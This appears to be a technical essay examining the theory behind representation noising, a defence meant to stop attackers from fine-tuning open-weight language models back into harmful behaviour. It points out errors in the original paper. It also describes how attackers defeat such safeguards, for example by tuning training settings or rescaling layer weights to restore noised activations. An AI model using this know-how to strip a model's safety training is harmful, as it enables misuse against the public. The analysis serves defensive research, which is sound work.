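# Information-theoretic arguments that representation noising should resist relearning

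## The claim, the setting and the terms

Representation noising (RepNoise) is meant to make a language model hard to retrain for harmful uses. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Representation Noising*. Developers can apply it before they publish the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. They train the model until its activations on harmful text, the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and answer, look like random noise.

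Representation noising is meant to work by removing information about harmful text from a model's activations. If the activations on a harmful prompt contain nothing about the harmful text that would answer it, then later training on harmful examples should need a great many steps of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights in steps to reduce error, to restore the harmful ability. Rosati and colleagues express this condition as low mutual information between activations and harmful text, and they offer a theorem connecting that quantity to how easily training reaches a harmful model.

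Developers already train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but earlier studies cited in the paper suggest that this training only suppresses or routes around the harmful material inside the network. A short run of fine-tuning (further training, usually on a much smaller dataset) then brings the material back. The paper's method targets the activations because removing the material should withstand fine-tuning better than suppressing it.

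Results for RepNoise have since been mixed. The RepNoise paper reports that stronger attacks, with a thorough search over training settings, can still defeat it. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) recounts how another group overturned the original results by changing details such as the random seed and the fine-tuning data. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) says that existing approaches to training resistance "lack theoretical grounding", though Rosati was also lead author of the RepNoise paper, which contains a theorem. How well the defence performs is therefore a separate question from what the information-theoretic argument establishes.

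### One move for the defender, all the rest for the attacker

In an open-weight release, a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, adds whatever defence it likes, and puts the weights online. After that, it can do nothing to stop an attacker from downloading the weights, collecting harmful prompts with answers that comply, and training the model further on them. Zloczower and colleagues stress how much this favours the attacker, who can examine the released model before choosing the data, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and the length of the training run. A defender cannot win simply by training for longer, because the attacker chooses last. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reflects this by requiring that safeguards on open-weight models survive adversarial fine-tuning.

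RepNoise takes its threat model from an earlier paper by Rosati and others, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). The attacker's data pairs each prompt X with a harmful response Y. The attacker looks for weights that minimise the model's average prediction error on Y given X, and succeeds once some measure of harmfulness, such as a toxicity classifier's score, passes a threshold φ. The defender sets φ and decides what counts as harm. Because the attacker has the weights, they can also change the architecture or the training objective, but the paper considers only supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers.

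The threat model excludes attackers who can afford to train a comparable system from scratch. No property of the released weights could stop them. The 2026 paper by Rosati and colleagues also excludes attackers with the budget to distil the released model, which means training a new one to copy its outputs.

Within these limits, a successful defence has to meet four conditions. Resistance means harmful fine-tuning takes as many steps as possible to pass φ. Stability means the defended model does about as well on harmless tasks as the original. Generalization means the defence also works against harmful examples the defender never had. Trainability means users can still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks about as quickly as before.

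*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* treats trainability as optional, since a model that nobody can train is still safe from harmful training. It recommends the condition anyway, because people might otherwise remove the defence for innocent reasons. Stability and trainability together rule out defences that simply wreck the model, so a defence that destroys information has to do so selectively.

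A model has strong resistance if no amount of training gets it past φ, and weak resistance if getting there takes at least a given number of steps. An argument about the speed of gradient descent can support only weak resistance, and its practical value depends on whether attackers can afford that many steps. Newer defences also aim only for weak resistance. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests its method for resistance, preserved utility and trainability, and concludes that the method slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

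### Information in bits

Entropy is average surprise. In the lecture notes *Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information*, Weissman (2024) defines the surprise of an outcome with probability p as log₂(1/p). A fair coin toss therefore yields 1 bit, and a draw from four equally likely options yields 2. The entropy H(Y) averages this over everything Y might turn out to be. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the surprise that remains, on average, for someone who already knows X. Mutual information is the difference between them:

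I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

For example, suppose the attacker has a toy dataset with four equally common prompts, a, b, c and d, and the target response is a single word, either "heat" or "mix". Each cell below gives the probability of a prompt and a word occurring together.

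| Prompt | "heat" | "mix" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| b | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| c | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| d | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

With four equally likely prompts, H(X) is 2 bits. The two words are equally likely overall, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Prompts a and d determine the word, while prompts b and c leave both words equally likely, so the average remaining surprise H(Y|X) is 0.5 bits. Knowing the prompt therefore reduces the average surprise about the word by I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. The other formula gives the same result, since the joint entropy H(X,Y) is 2.5 bits and 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5.

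The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, p, departs from another, q. It is the average of log₂(p/q), with outcomes weighted by p. It equals zero only when the two distributions match, and exchanging p and q generally changes its value. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the actual joint distribution from the one that would hold if the variables were independent. In the toy dataset, independence would put 1/8 in every cell. Cells that hold 1/8 or are empty contribute nothing. The two cells that hold 1/4 contribute 1/4 × log₂(2) each, for a total of 0.5 bits, as before.

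Rosati and colleagues rely on a variant of this formula. For an input X and activations Z, I(X;Z) is the average KL divergence between the distribution of Z for one input and the distribution of Z over all inputs. If Z has the same distribution for every input, the divergence and the mutual information are both zero. Noise is appealing because its distribution can be made independent of the input.

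Variables A, B and C form a Markov chain, A → B → C, when A gives no further information about C once B is known. By the data processing inequality, I(A;C) is then no larger than either I(A;B) or I(B;C). Tulsiani (2025) proves this in *Information and Coding Theory*. C adds no information about A once B is known, so the pair (B,C) has exactly as much information about A as B alone. Discarding B from the pair cannot increase that information, so I(A;C) is at most I(A;B).

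A network computes its activations from the prompt without access to the answer in the dataset, so Y → X → Z is a Markov chain. Suppose a crude network's Z takes one value for prompts a and b and another for c and d. Given the value for a or b, "heat" is the right word three times in four. H(Y|Z) is then about 0.81 bits, so I(Z;Y) is about 0.19 bits, down from the 0.5 bits in the prompt itself. The loss occurs because the network has merged a, where the word is certain, with b, where two words are equally likely. If Z had a different value for each of the four prompts, it would keep all 0.5 bits, whatever those values were. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) lists invariance under invertible transformations among the basic properties of mutual information.

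### Layers, the residual stream and the loss

RepNoise works on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each into a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the RepNoise experiments use the small Llama 2 chat model, which has 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

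*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that a layer adds to its input rather than replacing it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the stream at any depth equals the input embeddings plus everything the blocks have added so far. So "the activations of layer 5" can mean either what layer 5 adds or the stream after that addition. The difference matters for any claim about lost information, because a layer may add something useless while the stream still carries information about the prompt.

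For a network without such bypasses, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, chain the data processing inequality from layer to layer. Writing Z₁ and Z₂ for the activations of successive layers, and Ŷ for the text that the model itself predicts, they get

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;Z₁) ≥ I(Y;Z₂) ≥ … ≥ I(Y;Ŷ)

If a layer loses information about Y, no later layer can restore it. This holds in a transformer if each Z stands for the residual streams of all the tokens together, because the next layer takes only those as input. It does not hold if each Z stands only for what a layer adds to the streams.

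After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the average of log(1/q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Practitioners mostly use natural logarithms, but bits are more convenient here. Weissman shows that cross-entropy never falls below entropy, so the data limit how low the loss can go. In the toy dataset, a model that always rates "heat" and "mix" as equally likely has a loss of 1 bit, and one that makes perfect use of the prompt has a loss of 0.5 bits. If the later layers receive only the crude two-valued Z, no choice of weights in those layers can bring the loss below 0.81 bits.

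In general, the floor on the loss is H(Y) − I(Z;Y), and much of the intuition for RepNoise comes from this formula. The less information the activations Z contain about the harmful response Y, the worse the best possible prediction of Y from Z. But the floor is fixed only while Z is fixed, and Z depends on the weights of the earlier layers, which the attacker also trains.

### Five quantities that look alike

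*Representation Noising* is inconsistent about which mutual information the method lowers. In a figure caption, it is between harmful representations and "harmful text sequences". In the description of the method, it is between activations and harmful text inputs. The appendix defines the removal of information in terms of the outputs, and also uses Y for both the network's output and the reference text that training compares it with. These variables behave quite differently, even on the toy dataset. The table gives values in bits for four possible networks, assuming that each can answer only "heat" or "mix".

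| What Z distinguishes | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Highest possible I(X;Ŷ) | I(X;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four prompts | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a and b from c and d | 1 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a and d from b and c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

I(X;Z) measures how much information about the prompt the activations retain, whether or not it is useful. The network that separates a and d from b and c retains one bit about the prompt, but that bit doesn't help predict the word. I(X;Z) is hard to measure in real networks. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) points out that it is infinite for a deterministic network with continuous inputs, so published estimates often describe the geometry of the activations rather than their information content. Text is discrete, so the true value is finite, but estimates from samples of high-dimensional activations may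 still be unreliable.

I(Z;Y) measures how well the activations predict the harmful response in the data. Rosati and colleagues use it in their formal definition, in which a representation has no information about Y when I(Z;Y) is zero, and removing information means lowering I(Z;Y).

I(X;Ŷ) measures how much the model's output depends on the prompt. It is zero for a model that answers every harmful prompt with the same refusal, even if the model's activations contain everything needed to comply. The RepNoise paper suggests that ordinary safety training may leave models in roughly this state. A high value does not imply accuracy either. A network that outputs "heat" for a and b and "mix" for c and d has 1 bit of I(X;Ŷ), twice the information the prompts carry about the right word.

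I(X;Y) depends only on how the dataset pairs prompts with responses, so its value is the same in every row of the table. Scrambling every weight in the model would not change how well the attacker's prompts predict the attacker's responses.

*Representation Noising* derives I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z) from the data processing inequality and concludes that minimising I(X;Z) also minimises I(X;Y). This is true if Y is replaced by Ŷ, because the network computes Ŷ from Z. It is false when Y is the response in the data, as the bottom row of the table shows, where I(X;Z) is 0 and I(X;Y) is still 0.5. Driving down I(X;Z) forces down both I(X;Ŷ) and I(Z;Y), but it does not change I(X;Y).

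The remaining quantity is the information Z carries about a binary label, "harmful" or "harmless". Rosati and colleagues train linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict this label, but a probe's accuracy does not measure I(Z;Y). In a dataset made up only of harmful prompts, the label never varies, so it has zero entropy and Z can carry no information about it. On a mixed dataset, a network could send every harmful prompt to the same vector and every harmless prompt somewhere else. A probe could then identify the label perfectly, even though the activations on harmful text would carry no information about which harmful response comes next.

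Training by either the attacker or the defender can change four of the five quantities, because Z and Ŷ both depend on the weights.

### The argument as three links

The case for RepNoise can now be set out as a chain of three claims, each of which could fail while the others held.

1. Noising lowers mutual information. If the activations followed one fixed Gaussian distribution whatever the harmful prompt, I(X;Z) would be zero, and by the data processing inequality I(Z;Y) would be zero with it. Actual training only pushes the activations in that direction, so it is an empirical matter how many bits really disappear.

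2. Low mutual information means slow relearning. Here the theorem comes in: according to Rosati and colleagues, the weights that minimise I(X;Z) also minimise the modelled probability that training travels from the released model to a harmful one. Zloczower and colleagues describe the aim a little differently, as leaving the harmful gradient without any usable signal at the released weights. An attacker is at the released weights for exactly one step, so everything depends on what the gradient looks like after that.

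3. The information must be low at every layer. RepNoise's authors conjecture that the defence works because it strips information about harmfulness from the whole depth of the network, where weaker defences mostly alter the last few layers. On their account, whatever survives in the early layers is there for the attacker to recover.

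## Information bottleneck theory and what representation noising takes from it

The idea that noise can remove useful information from a network draws on information bottleneck theory, which describes what a good representation keeps and what it discards. For example, a representation used to identify birds in photographs should keep the shape of the beak but can discard the colour of the sky. Rosati and colleagues use the theory's model of a network and its main inequality for nearly the opposite purpose, to remove useful information.

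### The objective

Given inputs X and targets Y, the information bottleneck is the representation Z that minimises

I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y)

The first term measures how many bits Z keeps about the input, so lowering it means more compression. The second measures how many bits Z keeps about the target. It is subtracted, so keeping more of those bits lowers the objective. The positive number β weights the second term against the first. With β = 5, one more bit about the target justifies keeping up to five more bits about the input. The minimisation is over encoders p(z|x), which give the probability of each value of Z for each input.

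An encoder works from the input alone, so by the data processing inequality, its representation Z can't contain more information about the target Y than about the input X (I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z)). Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* that if β is 1 or less, no encoder can beat one that ignores its input. They call the result the trivial representation and treat it as a failure to learn. With noisy data, the threshold can be well above 1. When they trained a model to tell handwritten 0s from 1s after randomly flipping a fifth of the labels, it did no better than guessing until β reached 3.25, and then accuracy rose sharply.

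Naftali Tishby and others introduced the information bottleneck method in 1999, and Tishby and Zaslavsky applied it to deep networks in 2015. They proposed that each layer should keep as much information as possible about the target Y and as little as possible about the layer before it. They wanted this compression because when a representation has many distinct values, few training examples fall on each one, and the data give a poor estimate of how Y depends on the representation. They presented this trade-off as an optimum for networks to approach, and saw no reason to believe existing training algorithms would reach it.

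### Sufficiency and minimality

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define the two properties that the objective trades off. A representation is sufficient when I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), meaning that it predicts the target as well as the input does. It is minimal when no other sufficient representation has a lower I(X;Z). (They put β on the compression term, so in their version a small β favours prediction.)

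They also define a nuisance as anything that affects the input but is independent of the target, like the colour of the sky. A sufficient representation can hold at most I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) bits about a nuisance, so removing this surplus also removes the information about the nuisance.

In a cleaner version of the toy dataset, prompts a and b always go with "heat", and c and d always go with "mix". The four equally likely prompts still carry 2 bits, but each one now determines its word, so I(X;Y) is 1 bit.

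| Encoder | Z for a, b, c, d | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| Minimal sufficient | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Fully noised | a random draw, the same distribution for every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lossless encoder keeps one surplus bit, which distinguishes the two prompts that share a word. The minimal sufficient encoder drops that bit without losing any information that helps with prediction. It has the lowest score when β is above 1, and the fully noised encoder has the lowest score when β is below 1.

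At β = 1 the minimal sufficient encoder and the fully noised one tie, along with everything in between. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, describe an encoder that outputs the right class with probability α and a constant otherwise. On the toy data, if the constant is a blank that stands for neither word, I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) both equal α bits. Lowering α from 1 to 0 moves the encoder from minimal sufficient to fully noised. At every point it has as much information about the target as its information about the input allows, although it only deletes the answer at random. Kolchinsky et al. conclude that a representation can be optimal in the bottleneck sense without being interesting or useful.

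### What RepNoise borrows, and what it turns around

RepNoise takes over the division of a network into an encoder, which maps X to Z, and a decoder, which maps Z to an output. The cut can fall at any layer. Kolchinsky and colleagues show how the training loss divides along the same line:

cross-entropy = H(Y|Z) + KL(p(Y|Z) ‖ q(Ŷ|Z))

H(Y|Z) is the lowest loss that any decoder can achieve from Z. The KL term is the extra loss from the network's own decoder using Z badly. A defence that raises the loss may raise only the KL term. On the toy data, a lossless encoder followed by a decoder that swaps the two words has a very high loss, but Z still carries the full bit about the right word, so an attacker only has to retrain the decoder. Rosati and colleagues added the noise loss, which acts on the encoder, after finding that raising the prediction error did not remove the ability to predict harmful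 text from the activations.

The representation noising paper also borrows an inequality from Wu and colleagues, but misstates it as I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Z). The original is I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z), which is enough for this step of the defence.

RepNoise and the information bottleneck have different aims. A bottleneck with a large β discards only the information that doesn't help predict the target. On harmful prompts, RepNoise tries to lower both I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y), as if β were negative. The best encoder is then the trivial one, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure. On harmless text, another part of the loss preserves prediction in the ordinary way. A single network therefore has to stay close to sufficient for one task while losing sufficiency for another. The theory doesn't guarantee that this is possible, because it defines sufficiency for one target at a time, and a model may use the same features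 (such as grammar or knowledge of chemistry) for both tasks.

Wu and colleagues also prove that the trivial representation is a stationary point of the objective, which bears on how stable the noised state would be. At this point, a small change to the encoder leaves both information terms unchanged to first order. A defender wants the attacker's training to start on flat ground like this, but above the threshold value of β the point isn't a minimum, and some small change lowers the objective at second order. Fine-tuning on cross-entropy has no explicit compression term, which corresponds to an arbitrarily large β. So if the prompts predict the responses at all, leaving the noised state can lower the attacker's objective. The result concerns encoders in general, so it gives no estimate of how many steps a transformer would need.

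### A slip in the definition of sufficiency

RepNoise's appendix describes sufficiency much as Achille and Soatto do, but its formula is I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z). Under the usual definition, Z is sufficient if it carries as much information about Y as X does. The RepNoise formula instead compares the information Z carries about Y with the information it carries about X, so it tests whether Z contains anything irrelevant to Y. The two tests disagree on two of the three encoders.

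| Encoder | Usual test: I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y) | RepNoise formula: I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Lossless | Sufficient (1 = 1) | Not sufficient (1 ≠ 2) |
| Minimal sufficient | Sufficient (1 = 1) | Sufficient (1 = 1) |
| Fully noised | Not sufficient (0 ≠ 1) | Sufficient (0 = 0) |

This matters because Rosati and colleagues define removing information as lowering I(Z;Y) until sufficiency fails. Under a literal reading of their formula, a lossless network fails the sufficiency test before any defence is applied, and a perfectly noised one passes it.

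The problem is worse in the noisier toy dataset, where prompts b and c leave both words equally likely. Its minimal sufficient encoder merges only b with c, so it keeps 1.5 bits about the prompt and 0.5 about the word, which does not satisfy the formula. To satisfy it, Z would have to carry no further information about the prompt once the word is known. "Heat" can follow a, b or c, so those three prompts would need the same distribution of Z. "Mix" can follow b, c or d, so those three would too. Only an encoder that treats all four prompts alike, and therefore carries no information, meets the condition.

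Substituting the usual formula corrects the mistake and restores the meaning that the appendix gives in words. Neither the noise loss nor the definition of "no information" as I(Z;Y) = 0 depends on the mistaken formula. The mistake may come from a difference in notation. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) writes sufficiency as I(x;z) = I(y;z), which looks identical to the appendix's formula, but it uses x for the representation, y for the data and z for the task.

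### Do networks compress by themselves?

Two years after Tishby and Zaslavsky described what networks ought to do, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that networks did it without being explicitly trained to. They trained a small network on a yes-or-no task with 4,096 possible inputs. Its neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1. To calculate mutual information, they sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins. The layers gained information about the labels in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase.

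Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that this compression largely explained why the network avoids overfitting. They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Once the error is small, random fluctuations in those estimates outweigh their average, and the weights start to drift.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed all of this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper. They reproduced the compression with tanh. With ReLU, a more common function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, information about the input only rose. A model with a single hidden neuron shows why. As its weight grows, tanh pushes nearly every output towards −1 or 1, so almost all outputs land in the two outermost bins, which leaves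 about 1 bit of information. ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs keep spreading out as the weight grows.

Randomness in training did not explain the compression either, since training on the full dataset at every step produced comparable compression. Saxe and colleagues also found that some networks generalised without compressing, while others compressed but did not generalise. Consistent with part of the original intuition, hidden layers did lose information about the parts of the input that were irrelevant to the task. However, this happened during fitting, and the total information about the input could still increase.

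The original researchers rejected the criticism. *Information Bottleneck* (2021), an exact analysis of networks with quantized activations, quotes their reply in the public peer review: "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Later work gave them some support. Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), lists several studies that observed compression with ReLU, including one that saw it only with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) found compression with other estimators. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Gabrié and others found it in ReLU networks when the task contained both relevant and irrelevant information.

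However, *The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites a review in which Geiger judged that compression was more likely absent than present, and an analysis that found it consistently only in the output layer. Compression evidently happens in some networks but not all, depending on the activation function, the penalties used in training and how researchers measure it.

RepNoise does not need such a law, because its loss is supposed to force the compression. It is harder for RepNoise to avoid the measurement problems that the dispute exposed.

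### Mutual information without noise

A trained network normally computes the same activations every time it receives the same input. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) shows what this implies for strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh. I(X;Z) is infinite for continuous inputs. For finitely many inputs, it equals H(X) for all but a negligible set of weights, because different inputs produce at least slightly different activations. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, I(X;Z) is therefore 12 bits before, during and after training. The rise and fall in the earlier plots came from the bins used to estimate I(X;Z), and with narrow enough bins the curve is flat at 12 bits.

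Goldfeld and colleagues built networks that add a little Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron's output, so that I(X;Z) could change. Two inputs become hard to tell apart when their activations lie close together relative to the noise, so I(X;Z) falls as activations form clusters. In a tanh network, the measured compression accompanied clustering of inputs from the same class. A penalty on the weights that prevented this clustering also prevented the compression, and test accuracy was 98 per cent with the penalty and 97 per cent without it. Binned estimates also tracked the clustering, so the earlier experiments had detected a real feature of the activations' geometry, though not a change in mutual information.

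An attacker who holds the weights may have a very simple way to repair a network even when its measured information is low, whether or not gradient descent would find that repair quickly. Suppose a layer's activations shrink by a factor of a thousand. With bins of fixed width, they may all fall into one bin, and the measured information drops to zero. Multiplying the next layer's weights by a thousand makes the network behave exactly as before. Saxe and colleagues similarly describe a family of linear networks that compute the same function but differ in measured information.

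The finite case applies to prompts. If a transformer is injective, meaning that no two prompts produce identical activations, then I(X;Z) on the harmful prompts equals H(X) both before and after noising, so minimising it would not favour any particular weights. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, identified this as a general problem. In a deterministic network, the bottleneck objective is either infinite for almost all weights or piecewise constant, and gradient descent can't use it in either case. The claim that RepNoise lowers I(X;Z) therefore has no definite meaning without a stated noise level or bin width. Numerical rounding in a computer supplies a bin width, but a very fine one.

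Even with noise in place, estimating mutual information requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer. For one set of plots, Goldfeld and colleagues needed 4 billion samples to meet their error guarantee, but they used 4 million after checking that more didn't change the result. That network's hidden layers had ten neurons or fewer, whereas a language model's activations contain thousands of numbers for each token.

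I(Z;Y) also doesn't measure how complicated the function from Z to Y is. If each prompt occurs only once in a dataset, the prompt determines the response within that dataset, so any encoder that keeps the prompts distinct has all the available information about Y, even if its codes are arbitrary serial numbers. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledged in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that, for deterministic rules, mutual information cannot distinguish a simple function from an extremely complicated one, and they too proposed adding noise. An attacker's training time presumably depends a good deal on how complicated a function the decoder has to learn.

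### Recent work on language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in the pre-training of a language model, OLMo2 7B. They could not track every possible prompt, so for most of their results X was the identity of a single input token and Y that of a token to be predicted. They scaled each activation vector to the same length, compared its direction with a set of random directions, and assigned it softly to the nearest ones. This gave a distribution whose entropy they could calculate at scale. Information about the input and the output first rose together, then information about the input slowly fell. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did not compress much late in training.

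Conklin and colleagues measure good compression by the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z), with 1 as the ideal. RepNoise's appendix calls a ratio of 1 sufficiency, but it is properly a test for surplus information, which is how it is used here. Conklin and colleagues note that the true optimum may be below 1, as it is in the noisier toy dataset, where keeping half a bit about the word requires 1.5 bits about the prompt. Across six families of models, those closer to the ideal tended to do better on benchmarks. The estimator distinguishes directions only down to a chosen fineness and ignores vector lengths, so these results are best read as evidence about how activations cluster. They don't show that the model has irretrievably lost any information about its prompts.

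Other work gives reasons to expect a lot of surplus. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that nothing guarantees convergence to an optimal bottleneck, and cites findings that even late layers hold very rich information. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of activations at a single token position and found that it increased with depth. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which applies to all the token positions together, but it means that an estimate at one position is weak evidence of what the whole layer retains.

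*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) avoids the dispute over compression. It uses the data processing inequality to derive an upper bound on how well a model can perform, and makes no claim about what training discards. The sound part of what RepNoise takes from information bottleneck theory is also a bound, in this case a lower bound on the loss that holds only while the encoder is unchanged.

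## What the noising loss reduces

RepNoise trains a model on three terms at once. One keeps the model's prediction error low on harmless text, one pulls its activations on harmful text towards Gaussian noise, and one pushes up its prediction error on harmful text. In words, training minimises

error on harmless text + noise weight × noise loss − ascent weight × error on harmful text

The noise loss is the part that should lower I(X;Z). The form stated in the paper would do so in a network with internal randomness. The authors ran a different form on an ordinary transformer, and that form can be low even when the activations identify every prompt.

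### The three terms

Both prediction errors are ordinary cross-entropy. For the main experiments, Rosati and colleagues took 10,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers labelled safe or unsafe by crowdworkers. They paired each question with a harmful answer and a safe one. The Llama 2 chat model wrote the safe answers itself, and a classifier checked them. The "harmless" term therefore trains the model on safe answers to harmful questions and includes no general text. The model still kept its general ability, as its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 0.46 to 0.45.

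The ascent loss is meant to increase the model's prediction error on the harmful answers. The paper's formulas contain a sign error. They define the ascent loss as minus the prediction error and then subtract it, so following them literally would train the model to write harmful text. The pseudocode has the intended sign.

The paper states the noise loss as KL(p(Z|X) ‖ N(0,I)), where N(0,I) is noise whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1.

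The paper is inconsistent about which loss α and β weight. The formula for the objective puts α on the noise loss and β on the ascent loss, but the pseudocode swaps them. β is the ascent weight in the appendix on probes and the noise weight in the appendix on sensitivity. The main runs used α = 1 and β = 0.001, so one term had a thousand times the weight of the other, but it is unclear which. Knowing this would help, though it wouldn't be enough to show which term dominated training, because the two have different natural scales. The value of β did affect the results. After a strong attack, the harmfulness score was 0.75 with β at 0.0001, 0.12 at 0.001 and 0.38 at 0.01.

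### The algorithm as run

Each training step draws a batch of questions with their paired answers. One appendix gives the batch size as 8 and another as 4, which is consistent with four questions with two answers each.

In one of the paper's example pairs, both texts open with the same question about picking pockets. One continues with a refusal and the other with tips. A mask excludes the tokens the two texts share, mainly the question, from both the noise loss and the ascent loss. Rosati and colleagues use the mask because the model must still understand harmful questions to refuse them properly.

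RepNoise uses a mask to push only the activations on the harmful answer toward noise, which narrows the claim about information. At each token of that answer, X is the question plus the answer so far, and Y is the next token. The attention blocks can still use the question's activations, which the noise loss does not target.

The algorithm then takes, layer by layer, the output of the feed-forward block (also known as the MLP) before the model adds it to the residual stream. The authors explain that after the addition, each layer's activations resemble those of the layer before, and whatever is specific to the layer gets lost. They also tried other places, such as the output of the attention block, and found this one the most effective. Because the noise loss acts on the block's output before it joins the residual stream, the stream can still carry information past the noised block.

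At every layer, the algorithm computes a prediction error and the noise loss for that layer's output on the harmful answers. To get a prediction, it applies the language-model head, the final matrix that turns activations into next-token probabilities, directly to the layer's output. Rosati and colleagues compare this to the tuned lens, a technique for reading off what a model would predict if it stopped partway. But the head normally takes the residual stream after the last layer as input, so a high error at layer 5 may only mean that the head can't decode the information in that layer's output.

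The algorithm averages each number over the layers, and takes the logarithm of the average prediction error before subtracting it. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so without the logarithm the ascent loss could grow until it outweighed everything else. The logarithm divides the gradient by the average error, so at an average error of 10, the gradient is a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Because the logarithm applies to the average, one layer with a very large error also shrinks the gradient for all the others.

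The loop makes the defence fairly slow because the head has to run once per layer, but both the defence and the attack take little compute. On four A40 GPUs, a defence with 10,000 samples took just under two hours, compared with 26 minutes for an attack of the same size.

### Why the stated loss would work with a random encoder

Consider a network with a random element in its activations, so that the same input gives a different Z each time. I(X;Z), as before, is the average KL divergence of p(z|x) (Z for one input) from p(z) (Z over all inputs). Computing p(z) is hard, so replace it with some fixed distribution r(z). For any x and z,

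log [p(z|x)/r(z)] = log [p(z|x)/p(z)] + log [p(z)/r(z)]

Now average over inputs and over the activations that each input produces. The left side becomes the average KL divergence of p(z|x) from r(z). The first term on the right becomes I(X;Z), and the second depends only on z, so it becomes a single divergence:

average of KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z))

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is an upper bound on I(X;Z). When r(z) is N(0,I), the left side is exactly the noise loss in the paper. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues trained networks with this bound in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016). The bound is called variational because it replaces a distribution that is hard to compute with a convenient one. As *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) notes, the last term is the gap between the bound and I(X;Z), and it is zero when the overall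 distribution of Z is r(z).

Suppose there are two equally likely prompts and Z is a single number. One prompt gives a Gaussian centred on −1 and the other a Gaussian centred on 1, both with variance 1. The divergence from N(0,1) is 0.72 bits for each prompt, so the upper bound on the mutual information is also 0.72 bits. The true mutual information is about 0.49 bits. If training moves both centres to 0, the bound and the mutual information both fall to zero.

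The bound also works in practice. Alemi and colleagues applied it to a network that reads handwritten digits and gradually raised the weight on the KL term. Past a weight of about 0.01, the error rate rose sharply. By then Z held less than log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, which is too little to tell ten digits apart. At high enough weights, Z lost essentially all information about the digit. RepNoise is meant to have the same effect on harmful text.

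But a transformer is deterministic, and Rosati and colleagues define it that way in their appendix. At every step, the algorithm draws random noise and compares the activations with it. It never adds the noise to the activations, and the released model contains none.

For a deterministic network, p(z|x) is a single point, and the KL divergence of a point from a Gaussian is infinite. In the two-prompt example, shrinking the standard deviation around each centre from 1 to 0.01 raises the divergence from 0.72 bits to 6.6, and every further tenfold cut adds another 3.3 bits. When the standard deviation is zero, the divergence is infinite whatever the weights are. Amjad and Geiger identified this problem with deterministic networks.

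### Comparing a batch with a batch

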